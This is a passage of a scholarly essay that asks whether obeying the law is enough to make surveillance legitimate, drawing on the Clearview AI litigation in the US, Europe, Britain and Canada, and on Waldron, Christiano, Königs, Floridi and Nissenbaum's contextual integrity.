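Organisations also help to decide what counts as obeying the law. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights statutes that banned discrimination without explaining how to prevent it. Employers wrote policies, appointed officers and set up complaint procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that many of these measures were symbolic, since a company could have all of them and still discriminate. Judges nonetheless came to accept them as evidence of compliance, which gave other employers a reason to copy them.

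For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers. He described companies that met their duties with checklists, assessments and off-the-shelf compliance software, while the people designing products gave privacy little thought. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), reporting that privacy officers at leading companies had real influence and often went beyond what the law required. Both findings may be accurate, because Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed respected senior officers, and a company can have a committed privacy chief whom its engineers never meet.

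This is a problem for the sufficiency thesis. Suppose a statute requires the city to protect residents from unnecessary intrusion, and the city responds with a 40-page impact assessment that no officer reads. A defender of the thesis can say that the city has broken the law, so the thesis does not cover it. But if judges accept the assessment as enough, then in practice the statute requires only an assessment, and the city has complied. A law may lose much of its original moral standard this way, even if the legislature never amends it.

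### A proposal to recognise more harms

Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove think judges should recognise a much wider range of injuries. *Privacy Harms* (2022) sorts privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. It classes chilling effects and loss of control over one's data as autonomy harms, so the worshipper who stays at home would have a harm to plead.

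More radically, Citron and Solove suggest that courts should first ask what a lawsuit is for. If the plaintiff wants compensation, it makes sense to ask what she lost. But many privacy statutes let individuals sue in order to deter companies, and Citron and Solove argue that courts should not require proof of harm in those cases. A company that secretly collects data from ten million people may gain a great deal even if the harm to each person is too small to measure.

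In *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), María Angel and Ryan Calo object to the wider approach, which Solove had developed in earlier work. They argue that listing the things people call privacy problems gives no way to tell where privacy ends, and that the field needs an account of what is distinctive about privacy. Citron and Solove's list of harms includes "thwarted expectations", and judges might well ask where a harm that broad ends.

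Business groups worry more about the size of the damages. Illinois lets people sue over biometric data without proving harm, and in 2023 its highest court held that a company breaks the law each time it scans an employee's finger. White Castle, a hamburger chain, calculated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Illinois legislators limited such awards the following year. That change answers the objection fairly well, because multiplying damages by the number of scans made the sum absurd. A court can recognise a harm and still order a modest payment, or just order the company to stop.

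### What Clearview AI collects and sells

Many of these problems have come up in litigation over the face-search company Clearview AI. A federal appeals court's opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), describes how the company's product works. Software copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers that represents its geometry. When a customer uploads a picture of someone they cannot identify, Clearview computes a vector for that face, searches its database for similar ones, and returns the matching photographs with links to their source pages. Those pages may give the person's name, and may also reveal their friends, politics and religion, depending on where the photographs were taken.

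A search can therefore find people who never posted anything. The resident appears in the background of a stranger's picture of a union rally. No caption or tag names her, but an officer with a photograph of her could find the picture in seconds.

Clearview had scraped more than three billion photographs by the time people began suing it, according to *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors in the case. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* reports that the company now advertises more than 70 billion, an average of about eight for every person alive.

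Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's, which became a defendant in the litigation. Today Clearview sells only to government agencies and their contractors. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* describes as covering "identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects". Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year, $225,000 contract in February 2026, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. The Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations, according to Kimery's (2026) *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

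Clearview's product does some good. In Florida, a public defender used it to find the passer-by who had pulled Andrew Conlyn from the passenger seat of a crashed car. Prosecutors had charged Conlyn with killing his friend by reckless driving, but dropped the case once the witness confirmed that Conlyn had not been driving.

Clearview's main defence is that it only searches what people have already made public. In *Response from Tor Ekeland Law on behalf of Clearview AI*, a letter to a congressional committee, the company's lawyers argued that it runs a search engine like Google or Bing, which also copy web pages without asking (Ekeland, 2020). On this view, search results are a form of speech, and regulating them is like the government telling people which library books they may borrow.

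The comparison is fair as far as copying goes. But a Google user normally searches with a name or other words, whereas Clearview's customer searches with a face, which people cannot easily avoid showing in public. In August 2021 an Illinois state judge, Pamela Meyerson, made a similar distinction. She accepted that the First Amendment protects some of what Clearview does, but held that the state could still require consent before a company extracts a faceprint from a photograph, even a public one.

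### Illinois law and a settlement paid in shares

Meyerson was applying the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). It forbids private companies to collect a scan of a person's face geometry without telling them in writing and getting their written permission. The Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In a 2019 case about an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation.

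State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rule, so the two sides in one early case reversed their usual arguments. Clearview wanted to be in federal court and argued that the plaintiffs had suffered a concrete injury, which the plaintiffs denied so that they could stay in state court. In January 2021 a federal appeals court agreed with the plaintiffs and sent the case back to state court.

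The American Civil Liberties Union brought the case before Meyerson with groups that work with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers, who may be in danger if a stranger can identify them. The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database, agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years, and had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. An Illinois statute thus led to limits on the company's private sales nationwide, but police outside Illinois could still buy access.

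Other plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Their claim was strong, but Clearview was worth only an estimated $225 million. If one million people in Illinois had each won $1,000, it would have owed $1 billion, more than four times that amount. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore agreed to accept a stake in the company as payment. The class would receive the equivalent of 23 per cent of Clearview, or about $51.75 million, if the company went public or was acquired. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 per cent of the revenue Clearview had earned since the settlement's final approval.

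The agreement did not require Clearview to change any of its practices. All eight of the original class representatives rejected it, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed it. The objectors complained that people who had sued to stop Clearview would now get more money if it grew. A district judge approved the settlement anyway in March 2025.

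On 13 July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated that approval because of how the class divided the money. Members from Illinois were to get ten shares each, those from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If someone in Chicago received $100, someone in Ohio would receive $10 for the same treatment. Those ratios might be fair, because Illinois has the strongest statute, but every representative who approved them came from one of the favoured states, and nobody had bargained for the people with one share. Hamilton, writing for the court, found no inherent problem with the payment in shares or the lack of an order against Clearview. The earlier settlement had already dealt with the best claims for an injunction, and a company was unlikely to sign away its whole business. The court sent the case back to the district judge.

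The court also addressed Clearview's legality in the rest of the country, noting that the objectors had "not identified any statutes that Clearview's current business practices clearly violate". The company had extended its opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric laws required it. The court left legislators to decide whether Clearview does more harm than good, and they were still debating it. New York's senate had passed a biometric privacy bill the month before.

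### Fines in Europe

European regulators readily found against Clearview, because the GDPR protects public photographs and is especially strict about biometric data. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year, because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting the data of people in France. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million. The fines total about €96 million. Clearview has some $16 million in annual recurring revenue and no profit, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*.

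Clearview seems to have paid none of the fines. Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023) reported that the company had refused to pay the French fine. Clearview's chief lawyer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable". He may be right in practice, since Clearview has no office or customers in the EU and so has little there for a regulator to seize.

Europeans have had more success enforcing privacy law against those they can reach. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police more than $300,000 in 2021 for using Clearview's product. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that also named Clearview's managers, whom authorities might be able to reach if they travel to Europe, even if the company does not operate there.

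### The British appeal

The British case has turned on whether the regulator had power over Clearview. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined the company more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023. By then all of Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies or their contractors, and the judges held that such agencies' activities fall outside European and British data protection law, as Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First Tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains.

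Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. As 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* puts it, immunity belongs to those who exercise a state's authority, and Clearview was carrying on a business. The earlier reasoning had some appeal, because courts generally avoid judging foreign governments, a practice called comity. It would also be strange for a British regulator to decide which tools a detective in Texas may use to catch a Texan suspect.

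The judges also had to decide whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour. The law applies to a company with no UK office if it offers goods or services to people in the UK, or if its work relates to monitoring their behaviour there. The regulator relied on the monitoring rule, and Clearview replied that it only answers searches. The Upper Tribunal held that collecting and sorting people's pictures for later use can be monitoring even if no human looks at them. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* reports that the tribunal compared this to a CCTV camera, which monitors a street from the moment it starts recording.

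Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company still denied monitoring anyone and warned that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case on the regulator's side, told the judges that Clearview must lose if they find that the company itself monitors behaviour, because Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK* (Rijo, 2026) gives this account of the arguments, which comes from an opponent of Clearview. The court had published no judgment by early December. If Clearview loses, the lower tribunal will still have to decide whether the company broke British law and whether the fine should stand.

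### Canada's commissioners and courts

In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly concluded that Clearview had broken Canadian law by collecting images of people's faces without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, said the company had put millions of innocent people in a permanent police line-up. Clearview had already left the Canadian market but kept the photographs. In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners ordered it to stop collecting images of their residents and delete those it held.

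Clearview replied that it could do nothing for British Columbians because it could not tell from a photograph where somebody lived. This was not very convincing, since the company had found a way to filter out people in Illinois when it needed to. In December 2024, a judge in British Columbia upheld the province's order.

The Alberta ruling, in May 2025, is more favourable to Clearview's argument about speech. Justice Colin Feasby accepted that Alberta's law applied to the company and that the commissioner could reasonably find its purpose improper. But he held that the law restricted freedom of expression too much. It let organisations use publicly available information without consent if it came from a source such as a newspaper, book or magazine, but not if it came from an ordinary web page. Read literally, the law would have required Google to get consent from everyone whose information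 it indexes. Feasby struck out the words that limited the exception. Clearview's lawyers were therefore right that a rule against scraping can threaten search engines, but this did not make Clearview's own use of the pictures reasonable.

The federal commissioner also found in 2021 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using Clearview, because a public body may not collect information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The police disagreed, saying they had no duty to check whether their supplier had complied with the law. The city in the example could make the same excuse about the company that sells it the tool.

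### The border test

Suppose two women appear in the background of a photograph, one from Detroit and the other from Windsor, the Canadian city across the river. Clearview copies the photograph from an open web page and computes a vector for each face, and an American officer can then search for either woman. Canada's privacy commissioners would say that Clearview needed the Windsor woman's consent, but the Detroit woman would struggle to name a statute that the company had broken.

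A critic of the sufficiency thesis can use this pair to argue that something besides the law must determine whether the conduct is legitimate. Clearview seems wrong because it lets a stranger use a woman's face to find out who she is and where she prays, which is as bad for the woman from Detroit as for her friend. But if the thesis is true, Clearview may have a moral right to keep one woman's face and no right to keep the other's, even though only the law differs across the river.

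A defender of the thesis first has to say which law Clearview must obey. The thesis refers to the law of the place where a system operates, and the British appeal is largely a dispute about where that is. It makes more sense to say that Clearview operates where the people it tracks live, as well as where it has an office, because otherwise a company could make itself legitimate just by moving. But then Clearview has failed the thesis's test in much of Europe, at least in the judgment of regulators there, and a defender of the thesis should criticise the company.

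The best reply to the border test is that legitimacy may differ from one community to another. Norway publishes its residents' income and tax. Anyone with a Norwegian login can look up a neighbour, and the neighbour can see who looked. The United States treats the same information as confidential. It would be odd to say that either country wrongs its people by publishing or withholding it. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh privacy against openness, speech and safety, and each community needs a way to decide for itself. If law is how communities decide, the friends on either side of the river may have different claims because their communities chose differently.

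This reply defeats the simplest version of the critic's argument, which assumes that identical conduct must be equally legitimate everywhere. But it works best where a community has made a choice, as Norwegians have by debating their tax lists for years and changing the rules several times. Michigan's legislators have not passed a law like Illinois's, and Congress is still considering bills, so Clearview has turned Michigan residents' photographs into a face index for the police without either legislature having decided whether companies may do this.

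The reply is also awkward for Clearview. If legitimacy depends on each community's law, then Dutch law has a claim to govern the use of Dutch people's faces, and the company cannot treat a Dutch order as irrelevant because nobody can collect the fine. But not every community's law can make surveillance legitimate. If an authoritarian government legalised identifying everyone at an opposition rally, the protesters would still have a complaint. A defender of the reply therefore has to explain what a legal system must be like for its permission to make surveillance legitimate.

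## The argument that obeying the law is enough

A defender of the sufficiency thesis can answer that the legal system must be democratic. Citizens who disagree about surveillance then share equally in deciding which kinds to allow, and an agency that follows the result has treated them fairly, even if some of them hate it. This narrows the thesis, since obeying a dictator's statutes no longer makes anything legitimate, but it gives what remains much better support. The argument has five premises:

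1. People disagree about privacy in good faith, and they need common rules anyway.
2. Democratic lawmaking settles the disagreement and gives everyone an equal say.
3. A company or official who adds a moral condition to the law claims a veto over that settlement.
4. People can plan around known rules, but not around unwritten moral conditions.
5. Vague ethical duties lead to arbitrary enforcement or empty display.

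The defender concludes that an operator who obeys democratic law needs no further justification.

### Disagreement and an equal say

A shopkeeper near the mosque may want a police camera outside his door, while his neighbour dreads walking past it on her way to prayers. Neither has to be selfish or ignorant. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that people can take rights seriously and still disagree about what those rights amount to. A society can leave disagreements about how to read *Hamlet* unsettled, but it needs a rule on whether police may buy location data, because officers have to act while the debate continues.

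Waldron argues against the power of judges to strike down statutes. He rejects the suggestion that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, because people disagree about whether a decision violates rights and need a procedure that ends the dispute instead of restarting it. A defender of the city's tool can object on the same grounds to a rule that the agency may use any lawful tool unless doing so would be illegitimate.

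In Waldron's view, elections and legislatures come closest to giving each citizen the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. The result may still be wrong, and a citizen can consistently believe both that a law is a mistake and that it should prevail because the majority chose it. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that outvoted citizens should still obey the law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and a person who disobeys it fails to respect the others as equals.

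In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano (2011) bases the authority of democracy on public equality, the principle that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. It does this by giving them an equal vote, a minimum of economic resources, and rights to privacy and to freedom of conscience, association and expression. If a legislature knowingly violates the core of those rights, its decision has no authority, because it has abandoned the principle that gave it authority.

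Privacy is on that list, so a defender who relies on Christiano has to accept some moral limits on lawful surveillance, though narrow ones. Christiano thinks a seriously unjust law can keep its authority as long as it does not openly treat some people as inferiors. A statute letting police buy anyone's location data might pass this test, but one letting them buy only Muslims' data would fail.

### Questions the legislature never considered

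The city can legally buy the clinic record largely because of gaps in American law. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, two decades before the iPhone, and judges developed the third-party doctrine. Neither Congress nor the courts were deciding whether police should be able to buy records of a woman's movements from a company she has never heard of.

The defender can reply that no legislature votes on everything, and that in a free country people may do what the law does not forbid. They can add that Congress had a chance to stop such purchases in 2024, when the House passed a bill against them but the Senate did not.

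The freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid suits private citizens better than police forces. Waldron notes that almost everyone accepts that courts may restrict officials to what the law authorises, even when those officials are accountable to voters. When colleagues asked him how far his argument applies to officials acting under statutes passed long ago, he conceded that more needed to be said.

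Waldron also rejects the very similar argument, sometimes made by supporters of strong courts, that citizens tacitly endorse a judicial ruling if they leave it in place when they could amend the constitution. He answers that this makes the ruling the default and leaves its opponents with all the work of changing it. Opponents of data purchases are in a similar but somewhat easier position, since a ban needs only an ordinary statute. Congress's inaction is therefore some evidence of what voters will tolerate, but weak evidence that anybody decided in favour of the purchases.

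Waldron respects the argument that courts should be involved because legislators cannot foresee every way a statute will affect rights, so citizens need to be able to alert them to effects they missed. British judges, for example, can declare a statute incompatible with human rights while leaving it in force, and Parliament then decides how to respond. A procedure like this would let the legislature settle questions it had missed, but until it does, an agency cannot claim that the voters have already settled them.

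### People who cannot vote and people who always lose

Waldron assumes a society in which every adult can vote. Noncitizens cannot vote in American federal elections, so the noncitizen students the government investigated over their protests in 2025 could not vote for or against anyone responsible. Children cannot vote either, and many carry phones and post in public.

A defender can say that others represent children and noncitizens, who cannot vote. Legislators sometimes consider the interests of people outside their electorate, and noncitizens have relatives, colleagues and teachers who vote. This is more convincing for children than for noncitizens. Every legislator has been a child, whereas a politician who campaigns against noncitizens may gain votes, and noncitizens cannot vote against that politician. Even children get only part of what they need. A girl who turns 18 can help to change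 the law, but she can't retrieve every copy of the data that a broker collected about her at 14.

Christiano thinks an equal say is especially appropriate where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. A permanent resident who works, rents and sends her children to school in the city has much the same stake in its laws as her neighbours. On this reasoning, she has a strong claim to an equal say, and the agency's compliance with a statute she had no part in making is a weaker justification to her than to her neighbours.

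Foreigners abroad whose messages American agencies collect under Section 702 have a smaller stake, but Christiano believes that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States, for now through negotiation between governments. A defender might add that these foreigners' governments spy on Americans, which may make the arrangement fair between states but doesn't give a Canadian whose emails the NSA reads an equal say in the rule that allowed it.

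Christiano describes a persistent minority as a sizeable group that can vote but almost never gets its way, usually because a larger group with different preferences can win every time without compromising. He thinks this violates public equality, since the minority has no real means of affecting the law. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, similarly argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality, and points to the inequality that persistent minorities face.

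This problem is different from an ordinary defeat, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the city has 500,000 voters, 10,000 of them Muslim, and a referendum approves the tool by 300,000 votes to 200,000. Even if every Muslim voted against it, at least 190,000 other people did too, so the worshippers suffered an ordinary defeat. If the result had been 490,000 to 10,000, with only Muslims voting against, the people who lost would have been exactly the people whose rights were at stake.

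Waldron would reserve the term "tyranny of the majority" for results like the second one, and only where the majority was also wrong about the minority's rights. He admits that his argument fails where a minority is isolated and faces prejudice. Giving judges more power may not help in such cases if they share the prejudice, but the defender can no longer claim that the vote settled the matter fairly.

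He also assumes that most people care about the rights of others as well as their own. *In Defense of Judicial Review* challenges this with opinion research suggesting that Americans are ambivalent in their commitment to individual rights. Hall (2017) argues in *Liberal Democratic Surveillance* that surveillance can seem justified to people it does not harm, so a majority might not notice the problem. He also argues that the people it does harm cannot object in any meaningful way. This second claim is too strong as a general rule, since noncitizen academics in the United States sued over the arrests and won, though too late to spare some people weeks or months in detention.

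### Whether voters can authorise secret programmes

Although voters cannot approve a programme they have never heard of, they can approve a public rule that allows secrecy. For example, a legislature may openly let an agency tap the phones of foreign spies and keep the targets' names secret, because the agency could hardly catch the spies if it had to publish their names. The legislature may also have the agency report to a committee. The public then knows the rule, though not how the agency applies it, and can vote against the people who made it.

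This defence fails when the rule is secret. A citizen who read the law behind the NSA's phone-records programme would not have guessed that the government interpreted it to cover almost everybody's calls. Christiano requires that people be able to see that they are treated equally, which they cannot do when the interpretation is secret. Königs gives another American example, the Hemisphere Project, in which the Drug Enforcement Administration had access to a vast database of phone records supplied by the telephone company AT&T. The public learned of the project by accident, and until then voters who would have opposed it had no way to hold anyone responsible.

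### When a moral objection becomes a veto

A law that allows a city to buy a surveillance tool does not require the purchase. A police chief can decide against it without disobeying the law, and a resident who calls the tool illegitimate at a council meeting is taking part in democracy. Most moral objections to lawful surveillance likewise concern something the law permits but does not require, so the legislature has no grounds for complaint if people act on them.

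Sometimes an objector has the power to block a decision. If the council votes for the tool and the chief quietly refuses to install it, an unelected official has overruled elected ones. The Pentagon's demand that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models reflects a similar worry about companies. The worry is justified in the chief's case, but he can address it without believing that the tool is legitimate, by stating his objection openly and letting the council overrule him or accept his resignation.

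A second veto on legislation may also be worth having. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replied to Waldron that courts and legislatures should both be able to block a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. His argument does not depend on judges being better at defining rights. A second veto makes sense if wrongly allowing a violation is worse than wrongly blocking a harmless policy. Criminal courts make a similar trade-off when they let some guilty people go to convict fewer innocent ones.

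That reasoning is less persuasive when both choices threaten somebody's rights. If a veto blocks a camera that would have prevented an assault, the victim also has a serious complaint. Christiano adds that if a majority might violate a minority's rights, giving power to an even smaller minority does not reliably solve the problem. He would allow courts to strike down clear violations of public equality where evidence shows that courts do this well.

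### Königs on what democracies do with surveillance

Königs is concerned more with what a surveillance system helps the government do than with who approved it. He separates three complaints about such systems: that governments collect people's data, that somebody looks at it, and that somebody uses it for a bad purpose.

He uses his perfectly benign state to test whether collection is wrong by itself, and he thinks its citizens should welcome being monitored. The state enforces only just laws, its security keeps out hackers and prying officials, and its checks and balances rule out any future abuse. He admits the idea makes him uneasy, but he thinks this is because people have only known surveillance that carries the risks he has removed.

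Königs borrows an example from the philosopher Kevin Macnish to explain what people lose through such collection. A woman leaves her diary in a coffee shop, and a stranger keeps it unopened for half an hour before handing it back. She has lost what Königs calls control privacy, because the stranger could have read the diary, but she keeps her access privacy because he didn't. On Königs's account, losing control privacy matters only because of what might follow, whereas losing access privacy is bad even if nothing follows. He thinks people would be harmed if government agents listened to their conversations, even if the agents were perfectly virtuous and could never repeat what they heard, though he concedes that he is mostly relying on intuition.

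A critic could change the example so that the stranger takes the diary from her bag on purpose. Most people would say he had wronged her even if he never opened it. But he also took her property, whereas someone who copies a public post leaves the original in place, so the case doesn't clearly refute Königs. His argument is a fair answer to the claim that any large database wrongs everyone in it. It does little to defend the city, whose officers can open any file by typing a name.

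Königs then gives three reasons to doubt the legitimacy of surveillance in real democracies. They concern both the surveillance itself and the laws it helps to enforce. The simplest is that a democracy may build a system to catch terrorists and later become an authoritarian state that uses it against dissidents. The defender can say that only the later government does wrong, but a government that keeps ten years of records of everyone's movements when it needs one month's has made that wrong much easier to commit. The risk of such abuse may also already make people more cautious about what they do.

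Disproportionate punishment is a problem even if democracy lasts. The philosopher David Estlund observes that a law punishing some offence by boiling people in oil would not be legitimate even if a democracy had properly passed it. Königs thinks imprisonment for nonviolent crime is also inhumane enough to make some laws illegitimate, and that surveillance used to enforce those laws is then objectionable too. Many people would reject his view of prison, especially for large-scale fraud, but they could still accept that a fair vote cannot justify every penalty.

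He quotes Edward Snowden's remark that a world of "total automated enforcement" of, for example, every pet-ownership law would be intolerable, partly because surveillance can change a law's effect without changing its wording. Suppose a council sets a $1,000 fine for running a business from home when inspectors catch 1 offence in 100. An offence then costs $10 on average, but it costs $1,000 if software later catches every one. The council never voted for that hundredfold increase, so the defender cannot assume that its original vote settled whether the new enforcement is legitimate.

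The third doubt concerns existing democratic procedures. Many theories of legitimacy set standards that no existing democracy meets. Philip Pettit, for example, requires citizens to share control of the government equally, which they don't do where some have far more influence than others. Königs infers that the legitimacy of many laws, and of the surveillance that enforces them, is in doubt. Taken strictly, this would also cast doubt on ordinary taxes and speed limits, so Waldron's standard of reasonable rather than perfect fairness seems more sensible. Königs puts the point cautiously and does not conclude that governments should give up surveillance, because doing so could expose people to terrorist attacks. He thinks each operation needs its own assessment.

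### Clear rules and vague duties

Companies and police forces need to know in advance what they may do. A firm that has built a lawful product has a legitimate complaint if a regulator punishes it for breaking a moral rule that nobody had written down. A regulator that can enforce unwritten rules could also treat its friends more leniently. These are good reasons to attach fines and prison sentences only to published rules.

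The sufficiency thesis, however, is about whether an operator has a moral right to run its system, and someone can deny that right without asking for a penalty. The law is also not always clear. American courts have yet to decide whether police need a warrant to buy location data, and European law relies on open-ended tests such as proportionality. The people under surveillance often cannot plan at all. The resident did not know that using the weather app could lead to a police file, so she could not have avoided the app for that reason.

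### Floridi's hard and soft ethics

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2018) distinguishes hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is moral argument about what the law should be, including argument against existing laws. It helped to end apartheid, and it can support disobedience, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat. Soft ethics concerns what more an organisation should do once it has complied with the law, without breaking the law, getting around it or trying to change it.

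Floridi distinguishes hard ethics, which can change the law, from soft ethics, which means doing more than the law requires. A campaign to stop police buying location data would be hard ethics, while a European police force that deletes its search results sooner than it has to would be practising soft ethics. Floridi argues that compliance is "necessary but insufficient", just as a player can follow the rules of a game without making good moves. He thinks soft ethics is suitable only where the law is already on the right side morally, and so not in China, North Korea or Russia. In an earlier version of the article, he also named the United States as a place that needed hard ethics to change its rules.

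Someone who thinks obeying the law is enough can accept soft ethics fairly easily, because an agency may have every right to run a system that it could run better. Hard ethics does challenge that view, because it allows a critic to say that a lawful system is wrong and that the law should forbid it.

Critics suspect that companies talk about ethics to keep legislators away. Floridi (2021), in *The End of an Era*, largely came to agree, although he had often argued for self-regulation. He recalls that Facebook wanted codes of conduct instead of legislation, including a promise to keep children under 13 off the platform. He served on two Google advisory councils, including one on AI ethics that the company set up in 2019 and soon abandoned. The industry produced hundreds of codes and guidelines on AI, but many people saw them as "blue washing", his term for misleading claims or superficial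 measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. He concluded that law should replace self-regulation as soon as possible.

Floridi's account is persuasive partly because he had supported the policy and watched it fail. But he had also promoted soft ethics as good for business, describing it in *Soft ethics* (2018) as a way to find opportunities and manage risks. A company that adopts ethics for those reasons may drop it when it stops being profitable. Floridi still thinks soft ethics has a place alongside the law. *Making sense of data ethics* similarly treats European policy initiatives as additions to the GDPR rather than substitutes for it. In his foreword to the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group's *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), Buttarelli wrote that regulators now faced ethical questions that legal analysis alone could not answer.

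The defender is therefore right that voluntary ethics can be just for show, though companies can make a show of legal compliance too. But Floridi recommends better law as the remedy, and legislators can improve a law only if somebody first judges that what it allows is wrong. If obeying the existing law always made surveillance legitimate, legislators would have much less reason to listen to that judgment.

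### Legality as a reason that can fail

The democratic argument shows that legal compliance is a strong reason in an operator's favour, but not that it is enough. Philosophers call such a reason defeasible, meaning that it counts unless something outweighs or undercuts it. For example, other witnesses may outweigh a witness's testimony by contradicting it, or a lawyer may undercut it by showing that the witness was asleep at the time. Undercutting the testimony removes its weight as evidence without showing that it was false.

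Christiano thinks that a democratic decision loses its weight when it clearly violates public equality. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If a majority decision always had some weight, it should be able to outweigh such a small wrong, but he finds it hard to believe that it could. One of his critics holds that the decision still has some democratic value, though both would agree that the citizen should get her vote back.

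For surveillance, the difference affects who has to make the case. Suppose a council debates the city's tool in public, publishes the rules for searching it, hears from noncitizens as well as voters, and approves it with support and opposition from every part of the city. A critic then needs to show a serious wrong, such as officers using the tool to enforce a cruel law. The tool's legality counts for much less if the agency bought it under a statute whose drafters never imagined it, kept its rules secret, or searched mainly for people who cannot vote or are always outvoted. The tool could still be justified, for instance if officers used it only to find kidnapped children, but the agency would have to show that the searches did enough good to outweigh the harm to the people in the files.

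## Judging a use of data by the norms of its original setting

Even if legality usually counts in an operator's favour, a critic needs a way to tell which lawful uses of data wrong people. One proposal is to look at the setting the data came from. A patient who tells her doctor about a rash and her bank about her salary would be alarmed if the two shared that information, even if she had accepted terms that allowed it. Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of contextual integrity on reactions like this.

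### Privacy in public

In April 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM listing about 120 million Americans, with their addresses, estimated incomes and likely purchases. An estimated 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies cancelled the product in January 1991. They denied wrongdoing on the grounds that they had planned to use only public information and nothing intimate. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) thought the protesters had a real complaint that philosophers could not explain. Most theories of privacy covered the home, intimate facts or intrusion by the state, and offered little to people whose ordinary public dealings ended up in a database. She called this the problem of privacy in public.

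Defenders of such products argued that if you walk through town in a red sweater, you cannot expect other people to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, because that would restrict their freedom too much. This argument was so widely accepted that she called it "knock-down". American judges have extended it much further. In 1992 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning in the case of a man who had shredded his documents into strips 5/32 of an inch wide before throwing them out. Tax agents had put them back together, and the court held that he had taken that risk.

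Nissenbaum replied that the argument overlooks what happens when information moves between settings. She borrowed an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, in which a woman campaigns openly for gay rights in San Francisco but says nothing about her sexuality to her family and colleagues in Sacramento. Marching in public streets does not give everyone permission to tell her mother. In Nissenbaum's view, each setting has norms about who may learn what, and contextual integrity is preserved as long as people respect them. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she went further and called public surveillance an injustice, drawing on Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have their own standards of fairness.

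American law often ignores the difference between settings. *No Privacy in Public = No Privacy for the Precarious* describes *Doe v. Lockwood* (1996), in which a prisoner told a court he was HIV-positive when requesting medical leave for treatment. He alleged that a city health commissioner had revealed his status to a local newspaper, which identified him. A federal appeals court found no violation of his constitutional privacy because his request had already made his status public. But he had told the court in order to get treatment, which gave the newspaper's readers no reason to know.

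### Five parameters and a decision procedure

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of personal information with five parameters:

- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
- **Sender:** whoever passes it on.
- **Recipient:** whoever gets it.
- **Information type:** what it concerns, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition on which it passes, such as consent, confidentiality, a sale or a warrant.

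People who disagree about surveillance often miss each other's points because they mention only one or two parameters of an information flow. Defenders of street cameras say that any passer-by could see the same people. Nissenbaum answers that the transmission principle has changed, because you can look back at a passer-by but cannot see who is watching through the camera.

In her theory, privacy means that information goes where it should, not that it stays secret. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor therefore gives up no privacy. The theory also makes her suspicious of talk about trading privacy for security. If airport staff need to see a passport to keep a flight safe, showing it to them may be entirely appropriate.

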